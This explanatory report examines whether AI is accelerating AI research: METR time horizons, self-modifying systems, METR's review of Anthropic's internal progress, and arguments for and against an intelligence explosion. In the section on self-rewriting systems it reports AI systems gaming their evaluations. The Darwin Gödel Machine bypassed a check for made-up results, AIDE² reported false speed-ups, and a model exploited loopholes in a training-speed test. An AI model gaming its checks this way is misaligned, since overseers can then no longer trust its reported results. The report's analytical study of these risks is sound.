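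Tests with checkable answers give a much more favourable picture. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025) introduced METR's time horizon, the length of task, in skilled human time, that a model completes half the time. To compute it, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, METR first estimates how long each task takes a human expert. It then runs a model on the tasks and fits a logistic curve to its successes and failures. One can write the curve as

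*p* / (1 − *p*) = (*h* / *t*)^*a*

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes a person time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *a* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 50%. If *a* is 1, a model with a 16-hour horizon completes 80% of four-hour tasks and 20% of 64-hour tasks. The horizon therefore isn't a length below which the model always succeeds. It also isn't how long the model works, since an AI may finish a 16-hour task in much less time.

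Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) estimate in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the best horizon doubles about every 3.6 months, or grows roughly tenfold a year. It was about an hour in March 2025. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that by November 2026, recent models such as GPT-6 Astra could finish tasks that take a person about a working week. On METR's coding and optimization tasks, models usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, guessed that the best horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year. Cotra (2026) wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that by March this guess already seemed much too low.

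The individual figures are imprecise. Cotra gives Claude Opus 4.6 a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) take eight hours or more, and METR often has to guess how long very long tasks would take a person.

The trend in METR's time horizons is more reliable than the individual horizons. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed METR's data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people. A systematic error in those times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same amount does not change the doubling time. However, METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, which would change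 the doubling time, and the reanalysis could not rule this out.

A tenfold increase in the horizon also doesn't always mean the same gain in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that tasks that take people 2 to 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AIs. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. This finding makes some of the earlier progress look less impressive, but it can't explain the growth since March 2025, when the best horizon was already past that range.

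### Why checkable tasks may flatter AI

A precise specification defines the goal and what counts as success, which Kirgis's agents were bad at deciding for themselves. It also lets an agent keep trying. If each attempt at a problem has a 20% chance of success, ten independent attempts with a reliable automatic check give an 89% chance of finding a right answer and recognising it. Without the check, the agent has to choose among ten candidates and may choose a wrong one. Companies can also train models on tasks that a computer can mark, so models get far more practice at them.

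Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 466* that Claude Opus 4.7 finished one task in MirrorCode, a programming test from Epoch and METR, in 14 hours for $251. Epoch and METR think the task would take a person between 2 and 17 weeks. *Exploring the capabilities spike with METR's time horizon* quotes METR's suggestion that models do especially well on MirrorCode because its tasks have an exact specification, or because companies already train on similar ones.

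METR also gave models tasks that depend on judgment. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff found none of the evaluations useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kinniment and colleagues find that models are improving on hard-to-score tasks too, so the weakness may be temporary.

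Ramez Naam earlier argued that intelligence is too difficult to design for an intelligence explosion to happen. His *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with OpenAI's and Google's own figures for work inside the companies. For tasks that models complete 80% of the time, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. At one doubling every 3.6 months, a factor of 33 is about a year and a half of progress. A constant lag of that length would make little difference to whether a takeoff happens, but Naam finds that the gap is growing. Some of the gap may come from differences in how the companies and METR define and time a task.

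A high score can also fail to carry over to the system that researchers want to improve. Anthropic asked nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to find a way for a weak model to teach a stronger one, a stand-in for people supervising AIs more capable than themselves. Tokenfeed's *Claude crushed an alignment benchmark then flopped in the real world* reports that they beat a human team and came close to a perfect score in five days, at a cost of $18,000. When Anthropic applied the winning method to a production model, it found no statistically significant improvement. This is a serious failure for recursive self-improvement, because a gain that doesn't carry over to the next model can't help produce the one after it.

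AI agents do worse on automatically scored benchmarks that require new methods than on ordinary coding tests. *InnovatorBench* contains 20 research tasks, such as designing a reward for training or filtering data. Agents showed promise at the coding but were impatient, managed resources badly and struggled with changes to algorithms. Radar Digital's *FrontierML* (2026) describes a test of 25 research challenges in which agents had 12 hours and powerful graphics processors and could design their own experiments. All five models fell below the target. 新智元's *代码榜刷满分，AI科研却撞墙？* (2026) reports similarly poor results on MLS-Bench, which has 140 tasks in 12 fields. Because scoring on these benchmarks is automatic, the poor results can't be entirely due to how people grade open-ended work.

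### Systems that rewrite themselves

Other experiments let an AI change the software it runs on, or the training of a model, and keep the changes that help. The computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a "Gödel machine", which would rewrite its own code only after proving mathematically that the change would help. Such proofs are almost impossible to find for real programs. Current systems test each change instead, as 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026) explains in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？*. They propose a change, run it, measure the result, save what works and start the next round from there.

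The Darwin Gödel Machine (2025) is a coding agent that edits its own tools, prompts and way of working. It saves its versions in a branching archive, so a later version can descend from one that did not seem the best at the time. The underlying language model's weights and parts of the search stay fixed. The system scores each version on SWE-bench, a set of real bug reports from software projects, and on Polyglot, a set of programming exercises in several languages. Its SWE-bench score rose from 20% to 50%, and its Polyglot score from 14.2% to 30.7%.

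The developers also ran a version in which the agent that wrote the modifications never improved, and that version did worse. This is evidence that the gains compound, because the only difference was that better coding agents wrote the later changes in the full version. But the language model limits how much better tools and prompts can improve the agent, and the agent could not change the model.

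AlphaEvolve, which Google DeepMind announced in the same year, works on other programs instead of itself. Language models suggest changes to a program, an automatic evaluator scores the results, and the best versions become the starting point for more changes. It found a way to multiply two 4 × 4 matrices of complex numbers with 48 multiplications, one fewer than a well-known method from 1969. It also made an important piece of the code for training Gemini run 23% faster, which cut Gemini's total training time by 1%.

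AlphaEvolve runs on Gemini models, so this gain feeds back into AlphaEvolve, though weakly. In the equation for the compiler that compiles itself, a *k* of 0.01 gives a final gain of 1.01%, hardly more than the 1% from the first pass.

Most of the successors from 2026 follow the same pattern. Autoresearch, by Andrej Karpathy, has an agent edit the training code of a small language model and keep the changes that lower the model's error or the cost of training. AIDE², from the start-up Weco, improves the tools and instructions of an agent that runs machine learning experiments. In eight days, one agent rewrote another, and the rewritten agent outperformed a version that human engineers had been refining for two years.

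| System | What it changes | What stays fixed | How it scores a change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Darwin Gödel Machine | Its own tools, prompts and workflow | The language model and parts of the search | Two programming benchmarks |
| AlphaEvolve | Programs and algorithms | The evaluator | An automatic test for each problem |
| Autoresearch | Training code for a small model | The objective | Training error or efficiency |
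| AIDE² | The tools and instructions of another agent | The outer loop that tests changes | Separate benchmarks |

Agents have also competed on training speed. Prime Intellect had them reduce the number of steps needed to train a small language model with 124 million weights to a set level of error. They started from a method that took 3,290 steps and knew that somebody had claimed a record of 2,600. Kirgis and colleagues list this among the tests in which agents beat the human baseline. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* ran a similar test with an image-recognition network on a single graphics processor. Claude Fable 5 was the best of three models at the task and also at exploiting loopholes in its rules.

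A takeoff on fixed hardware would need gains like these on much larger models, where some of the techniques may not work.

Loopholes are a problem for almost every system of this kind. The Darwin Gödel Machine bypassed a check meant to detect made-up results, much as one of EURISKO's heuristics took credit for discoveries it had not made. AIDE² produced false speed-ups. R-Zero, which trains a model on problems it sets itself, has a related weakness because the answers it generates for training become less reliable over time. 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 concludes that hidden tests and private scoring prevent cheating better than instructions not to cheat. People still have to write those tests, and a system can improve only in ways that its tests detect.

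Most published results do not establish whether gains compound. Researchers could test this by giving the original agent and an improved one the same budget for the next round, then comparing how much each achieves on tests that neither has seen. The Darwin Gödel Machine's control experiment comes closest to this comparison. Weco claims only the first level of recursive self-improvement for AIDE² and has not demonstrated the second or third. In AIDE², one agent improves another, so the gains would compound only if the improved agent took over the rewriting and did it better.

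The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol autonomously post-trained the smaller Luna model* reports that Sol carried out the later stages of Luna's training from a fairly vague request. OpenAI says this saved its researchers several weeks. But Luna is the weaker model and is unlikely to train a better Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places both models below the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

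Published successes probably also make AI seem better at research than it is. METR (2026) warns that reports of AI contributions to research favour the cases that worked. A developer whose system improved for three rounds and then stalled has little reason to report the stall.

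## What has been observed inside AI companies

From 12 August to 29 October 2026, the evaluation group METR had access to Anthropic's internal records, which may show stalls as well as successes. METR's staff, equal to about two and a half full-time workers, interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees and examined benchmark scores, training computation, headcount and AI use. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

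Hardware, staff, training methods and AI assistance all changed over the same months, so METR had to judge how much each had contributed.

### How METR measured the speed-up

METR measured Anthropic's progress using AECI, the company's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. The data include models that Anthropic never released. METR dated these by when most employees could use them, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026).

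Other ways of analysing the same scores gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR added models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would exaggerate the later rise, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. METR said it would not be surprised if the true figure were as low as 1.3 or as high as 3.

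METR guessed that AI assistance caused about 80% of the current acceleration. It was confident that faster growth in training computation was not the cause, but thought other factors had probably played a part in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone makes it about 1.7 times as fast. If progress is instead 1.4 times as fast, the same 80% share means AI alone makes it about 1.3 times as fast.

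The index covers tasks with clear answers, and Anthropic's models now score close to the maximum on more and more of them. In *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, Lorica (2026) considers the finding significant despite such limits, partly because METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would stop progress from accelerating further over the next year.

METR also found that AIs could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on their own, although researchers saw "signs of life". This fits the experiments in which agents failed to complete good research projects. *AIs being bad at AI research says nothing about acceleration* argues that a company can speed up its research without automating whole projects, so tests of autonomous research are a poor guide to how fast the company's research is progressing. If an AI writes working code in an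 hour that would have taken an engineer a day, the engineer saves time even if the AI could never have chosen the experiment.

### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic could redact any information that was not already public, and METR could disclose that Anthropic had done so. The redactions cover most of the evidence METR found most informative, including intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it wanted to withhold information "that could accelerate other AI developers". METR's reasons for crediting most of the speed-up to AI are also missing, so readers have to trust its judgment on this point, which matters most for self-improvement. Even the full evidence might not settle the question, since METR says much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations.

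METR has some independence from AI companies because it depends on donations and takes no payment from them, as Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, though the companies do give it access and free use of their models. METR acknowledged that criticising redactions could cause it to lose future access. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed their work. Before METR had reached a conclusion, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divides its computing between capabilities and safety.

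Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to exaggerate its progress. But its earlier public statement, in August, was more modest than its private estimate. It said that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa, the private version of the same report gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure might plausibly exceed it. One leading indicator in that version implied 1.97. This makes it less likely that the doubling is a marketing claim, but METR and Anthropic could still both be misreading the same data.

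The factor of two matters because Anthropic's safety policy uses it to define a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress". Anthropic crosses the threshold if it observes or expects progress twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much, and AI's work on AI research could plausibly be the cause. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed its early warning threshold.

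In early November, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November it amended the filing to say that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. The statement is therefore partly a forecast and adds little to METR's evidence that progress has already doubled.

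### A jump or a steeper slope

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thinks Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the possibility that progress jumped once and then continued at nearly its old pace. Their scores kept rising steeply after Mythos, the family that replaced Opus as the company's largest. He writes that the public models alone could support a single jump at Mythos.

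*dprkay's Shortform* (2026) redraws METR's graph without its trend lines and with different selections of models. A jump at Mythos also fits the data quite well if the slope after it is 1.63 times as steep as before. dprkay suspects that two of the unreleased models are versions of public ones, because the dates match and the scores differ by less than two points. If so, the unreleased models add less independent evidence than their number suggests.

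The difference matters because using Mythos cannot have caused the jump at Mythos. If a larger training run caused the jump, it would be a one-time gain, and only the change in slope afterwards would suggest feedback. Even that change might come too soon for Mythos to have caused it, since a new model needs time to influence the design of its successors.

New training methods can also look like feedback. Epoch AI examined four measures of AI progress and found that three had accelerated at about the time developers introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before answering. The fourth measure, based on a machine learning test called WeirdML V2, had not accelerated. That test allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that recent training had not focused on. Reasoning models first appeared in late 2024, within METR's baseline period, so they do not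 explain the newer acceleration, but a similar improvement in training could.

A total's growth rate can rise even when none of its parts is growing faster than before. *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) gives an example from revenue. The combined revenue of leading AI companies grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. OpenAI had been growing three- to fourfold a year and Anthropic tenfold, so the total grew faster as Anthropic's share of it increased. An index that combines many tests might also speed up if it came to depend more on the skills that were already improving fastest.

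### More code and more research

Anthropic's best-known figure for AI assistance is the share of its code that Claude writes. *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Salvaggio, 2026) reports that in May 2026 the company put this at 80% of merged code, meaning code accepted into its shared software. The share alone does not show how much more code the company produces. Total output would be five times as large if people still wrote as much code as before, but it could also be unchanged, with Claude writing four fifths of the code that people would otherwise have written.

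Five times as much code does not necessarily mean five times as much research. AI code may be longer than it needs to be, or it may do minor tasks that nobody would have bothered with before. Researchers also read, plan experiments, wait for results and interpret them. If coding takes half of their time and AI makes it ten times faster, the whole job goes only 1.8 times faster. Even if coding took no time, the job would go only twice as fast.

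This arithmetic assumes that every project needs coding and other work in fixed proportions. In a discussion of an estimate by METR's Thomas Kwa, a reader pointed out that under this assumption the amount of code could at most double too, unless some of it was wasted. A larger rise would suggest that researchers had changed how they work, perhaps by replacing careful planning with quick trials. Another participant reported that their team could now test more product ideas but found good ones about as often as before.

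Anthropic has also published a measure of Claude's role in research. Associated Press' *What is recursive self-improvement?* (2026) reports that by September Claude led 26% of the company's model research and development, meaning that it could complete most of a task from a general instruction, with people supervising. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites results from CORE-Bench, which tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. AI systems succeeded about 20% of the time in 2024 and had nearly mastered the test fifteen months later. Researchers need to be able to reproduce results, but doing so does not require deciding which result to look for.

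Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, works in the other direction, from faster progress to faster researchers. She works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the redacted evidence. Her calculation has three steps:

1. Capability depends on training computation multiplied by algorithmic efficiency, so the growth rates of the two add. If each had supplied half of past progress and hardware growth stays the same, algorithms must improve three times as fast for total progress to double. If algorithms had supplied two thirds, they must improve 2.5 times as fast. Cotra uses a range of two to three.
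2. Researchers need computing for experiments as well as labour. If the two matter equally, research speed rises with the square root of labour, so labour must become four to nine times as productive.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy improvements sooner. After several months, the same pace requires even more labour, perhaps ten times as much.

Anthropic's staff informally estimate that internal models make them about twelve times as productive, which Cotra considers surprisingly close to her own figure. The match is weak support, because people tend to overestimate how much AI helps them and her figure could easily be much higher or lower. Her calculation also assumes that AI caused the doubling.

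If it did, the result counts against a very tight compute bottleneck. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5 and equal weights, unlimited research labour could at most double research effort, which is too little for algorithms to improve 2.5 times as fast. But METR ruled out faster growth only in training computation, so Anthropic may also have given its researchers more computing for experiments. A speed-up of 1.4 would also fit a tight bottleneck much better.

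### Naam's case against a runaway loop

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Ramez Naam (2026) says he thinks the feedback from AI helping to improve AI is real but too weak. He estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. He argues that AI's impressive gains in areas such as coding speed lead to much smaller gains in overall progress. Companies have kept up their pace only by spending exponentially more, and since ideas get harder to find, they may need better AI just to avoid slowing down. He expects very rapid progress by the standards of almost any other technology, but not a sudden explosion.

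The equation for the self-compiling compiler gives a rough estimate of the effect. The loop sustains itself when *k* reaches 1, so a loop five to ten times too weak has a *k* between 0.1 and 0.2. A gain and all the further gains it leads to would then total 1.11 to 1.25 times the original gain, so AI would progress at most 25% faster than it would without the loop.

METR's figures imply a stronger loop. If AI makes progress 1.7 times as fast and the process has settled down, *k* is about 0.41, two to four times Naam's estimate but still well short of 1. Cunningham and colleagues also found a smaller gap than Naam did, estimating the feedback at about three fifths of what sustained growth would need. These estimates all put the loop below the threshold, but they differ widely on how far below.

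When Naam published in September, before METR reported on Anthropic's unreleased models, one of his points was that nobody had seen runaway acceleration. METR's report does not refute him, because the doubling it found is not runaway acceleration. But it gives less reason to trust any curve fitted only to public models, because the newest evidence comes from models the public cannot use.

A curve fitted to past data can also miss a loop that is getting stronger. If *k* doubled every year from 0.1 to 0.2, 0.4 and 0.8, progress would be 1.11, 1.25, 1.67 and 5 times as fast as without AI, once the loop had settled at each value. A curve fitted to the first two years would show almost no acceleration and would not predict the jump in the fourth. But *k* might not keep doubling, and it could just as easily level off if AI took over the simple research tasks first.

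The choice of measure is also a problem, as it was with chess. Scores on a test with a maximum of 100% have to flatten eventually, however fast the underlying ability grows, so a fit can show diminishing returns merely because of the scale. Naam needs data on how each gain affects the speed of research, which companies rarely publish. He asks for better data himself, and notes that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

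### What the "self" includes

Salvaggio asks what the "self" in recursive self-improvement is. At Anthropic, Claude writes code and runs experiments, but people set the goals, supply the hardware and decide which results to trust, so the "self" that improves is a company that includes Claude. According to a technical paper he cites, anyone who builds a self-improvement loop assumes that an automatic signal can replace a person's judgment. Such signals exist for code, because a computer can check whether a program works, but Salvaggio sees none as good for the rest of AI development.

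He compares a closed loop to a microphone placed next to its own loudspeaker, which picks up its own sound until only a howl is left. AI agents are often copies of one model, so a thousand of them may choose similar tasks and repeat similar mistakes. He cites the agents of Kirgis and colleagues, which kept following approaches that had clearly failed.

The risk in this comparison is real, but a company can avoid a closed loop by using different models, bringing in new data, and keeping people in charge of the judgments that AIs make badly. Progress might then accelerate a great deal without any AI improving itself alone. For FOOM, what people still do matters more than where one draws the boundary of the "self". People who only have to approve a result once a week will barely slow the process, but a takeoff cannot happen in weeks if they must spend months deciding what each result means.

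### Gains that stay on the benchmarks

Reed (2026) argues in *The Goodhart Singularity* that even if AIs took over all of AI research, including the judgment, this would not quickly produce an AI that was superhuman at everything. The title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. An AI that improved itself against benchmarks inside a data centre would keep getting higher scores, but much of the gain would not carry over to the outside world.

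Reed argues that AIs become good at what they can practise, which explains why one can pass a bar exam without being able to work as a lawyer. The internet holds an enormous amount of actual programming work, but only descriptions of most other jobs and advice about them. Training on these is like learning chess from commentary instead of games. There is no comparable record of people negotiating with a militia or raising money for a company.

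One reply is that a better algorithm would learn from much less data. Reed answers that efficiency does not help when the relevant data do not exist. He also doubts that AIs could simulate the missing experience, because they could not tell whether the simulation was accurate. His evidence is that software maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that automatic graders accept. Some information, such as which of two new products customers will prefer, does not exist until people act, so nobody can simulate it in advance. Reed compares this with Twilight Imperium, a twelve-hour board game for which he spends weeks planning strategies that fail almost as soon as he plays real opponents.

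An AI might instead develop a general ability to learn, leave the data centre knowing little about business or war, and pick up both within days. Reed replies that nobody could perfect such a learning algorithm without testing it on varied real problems. This is the weakest part of his case. Mathematics, programming, games and scientific records already provide many kinds of problem, and researchers could hold some back to test whether an algorithm learns unfamiliar ones. It is uncertain how well success on these would carry over to politics or business, but people learn subjects that did not exist when their brains evolved.

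Reed also concedes that part of his argument is guesswork, and he thinks superintelligence is possible. He expects it to come from using AIs throughout the economy, which would take time and happen in public view. His argument does not rule out a rapid explosion in AI research itself. But the FOOM hypothesis also requires the resulting AI to be far better than people at nearly everything else, and Reed's objection to that step is serious.

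### The case that an explosion is near

*AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* (Olson, 2026) reports a warning published in September 2026 by researchers including OpenAI's chief scientist, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, a co-founder of Anthropic and Geoffrey Hinton. They pointed to AI's growing share of research and engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic. They estimated that once AIs match expert researchers, one developer could run a workforce equal to millions of the best human researchers. In one of their scenarios, a year's worth of advances takes weeks.

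If "weeks" means four weeks, progress would be thirteen times as fast as now, far beyond the doubling that METR found. The researchers did not say this was certain, and they named limited computing, tasks that resist automation, diminishing returns and slow training runs as possible obstacles. They argued that governments would have little time to react if these obstacles turned out to be weak, which one can accept while thinking an explosion fairly unlikely. They asked for mandatory incident reporting, independent evaluators, and ways to slow or pause the automation of AI research.

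METR's report persuaded several forecasters at the AI Futures Project that an intelligence explosion was closer than they had thought. The group had earlier published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of a rapid takeoff. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculated that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of that scenario. They all now expect that in 2027 an AI will make human researchers unnecessary, meaning that a company would rather have AI researchers alone than the best human team without AI. Before the report, even the member with the shortest timeline had put the chance of this happening before 2029 at 50%.

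Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AIs to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, possibly within months, and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He changed his mind largely because AI had advanced so quickly in fields such as mathematics, where a computer can check the answers. Salvaggio and Reed would reply that these are the fields where we should expect AI to do best.

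Cotra reasons that if today's AIs make researchers ten times as productive, better ones should help them more, and those researchers would then build the next AIs sooner. She writes that a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. That conclusion depends on the compounding, which a single year of faster progress does not establish.

### One speed-up or a compounding one

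A one-time speed-up and a compounding one can look alike at first but should diverge later. If AI tools had suddenly doubled the pace of progress in October 2025 and never improved again, the easy ideas would run out sooner while research staff grew no faster than before, so progress would slow. The standard growth model gives an estimate of the slowdown, assuming that hardware and software each supplied half of past progress, λ is 0.75, and research staff grows 2.4-fold a year, roughly as Tadepalli estimated. After one year, progress would be only about 1.3 times as fast as before the tools arrived, and after two years about 1.1 times.

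Over the first year, the pace would average about 1.5 times the old rate, which is at the bottom of METR's interval. An average of 1.9 would require the tools to have made progress more than three times as fast at the start. METR's central estimate therefore fits growing assistance better than a single improvement, but the interval is too wide to rule out the latter.

The next year or two should be more informative, provided that growth in computing does not change:

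| Pace compared with the old rate | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Falls from 2 back towards 1 | AI gave research a single boost |
| Stays near 2 | AI assistance keeps growing, but only enough to offset harder problems |
| Rises to 3, then 5 | The gains compound |

A rise would also have to appear in several successive models of similar size, so that one unusually large training run could not explain it. The tests would have to include new ones that models were not already close to mastering. The index alone might reveal the change slowly, because if models appear at a steady rate, a trend measured over six months is nearly three times as uncertain as one measured over a year. Anthropic's estimates of algorithmic progress would give a more direct answer, because they separate better methods from larger training runs, but they are among the figures it redacted.
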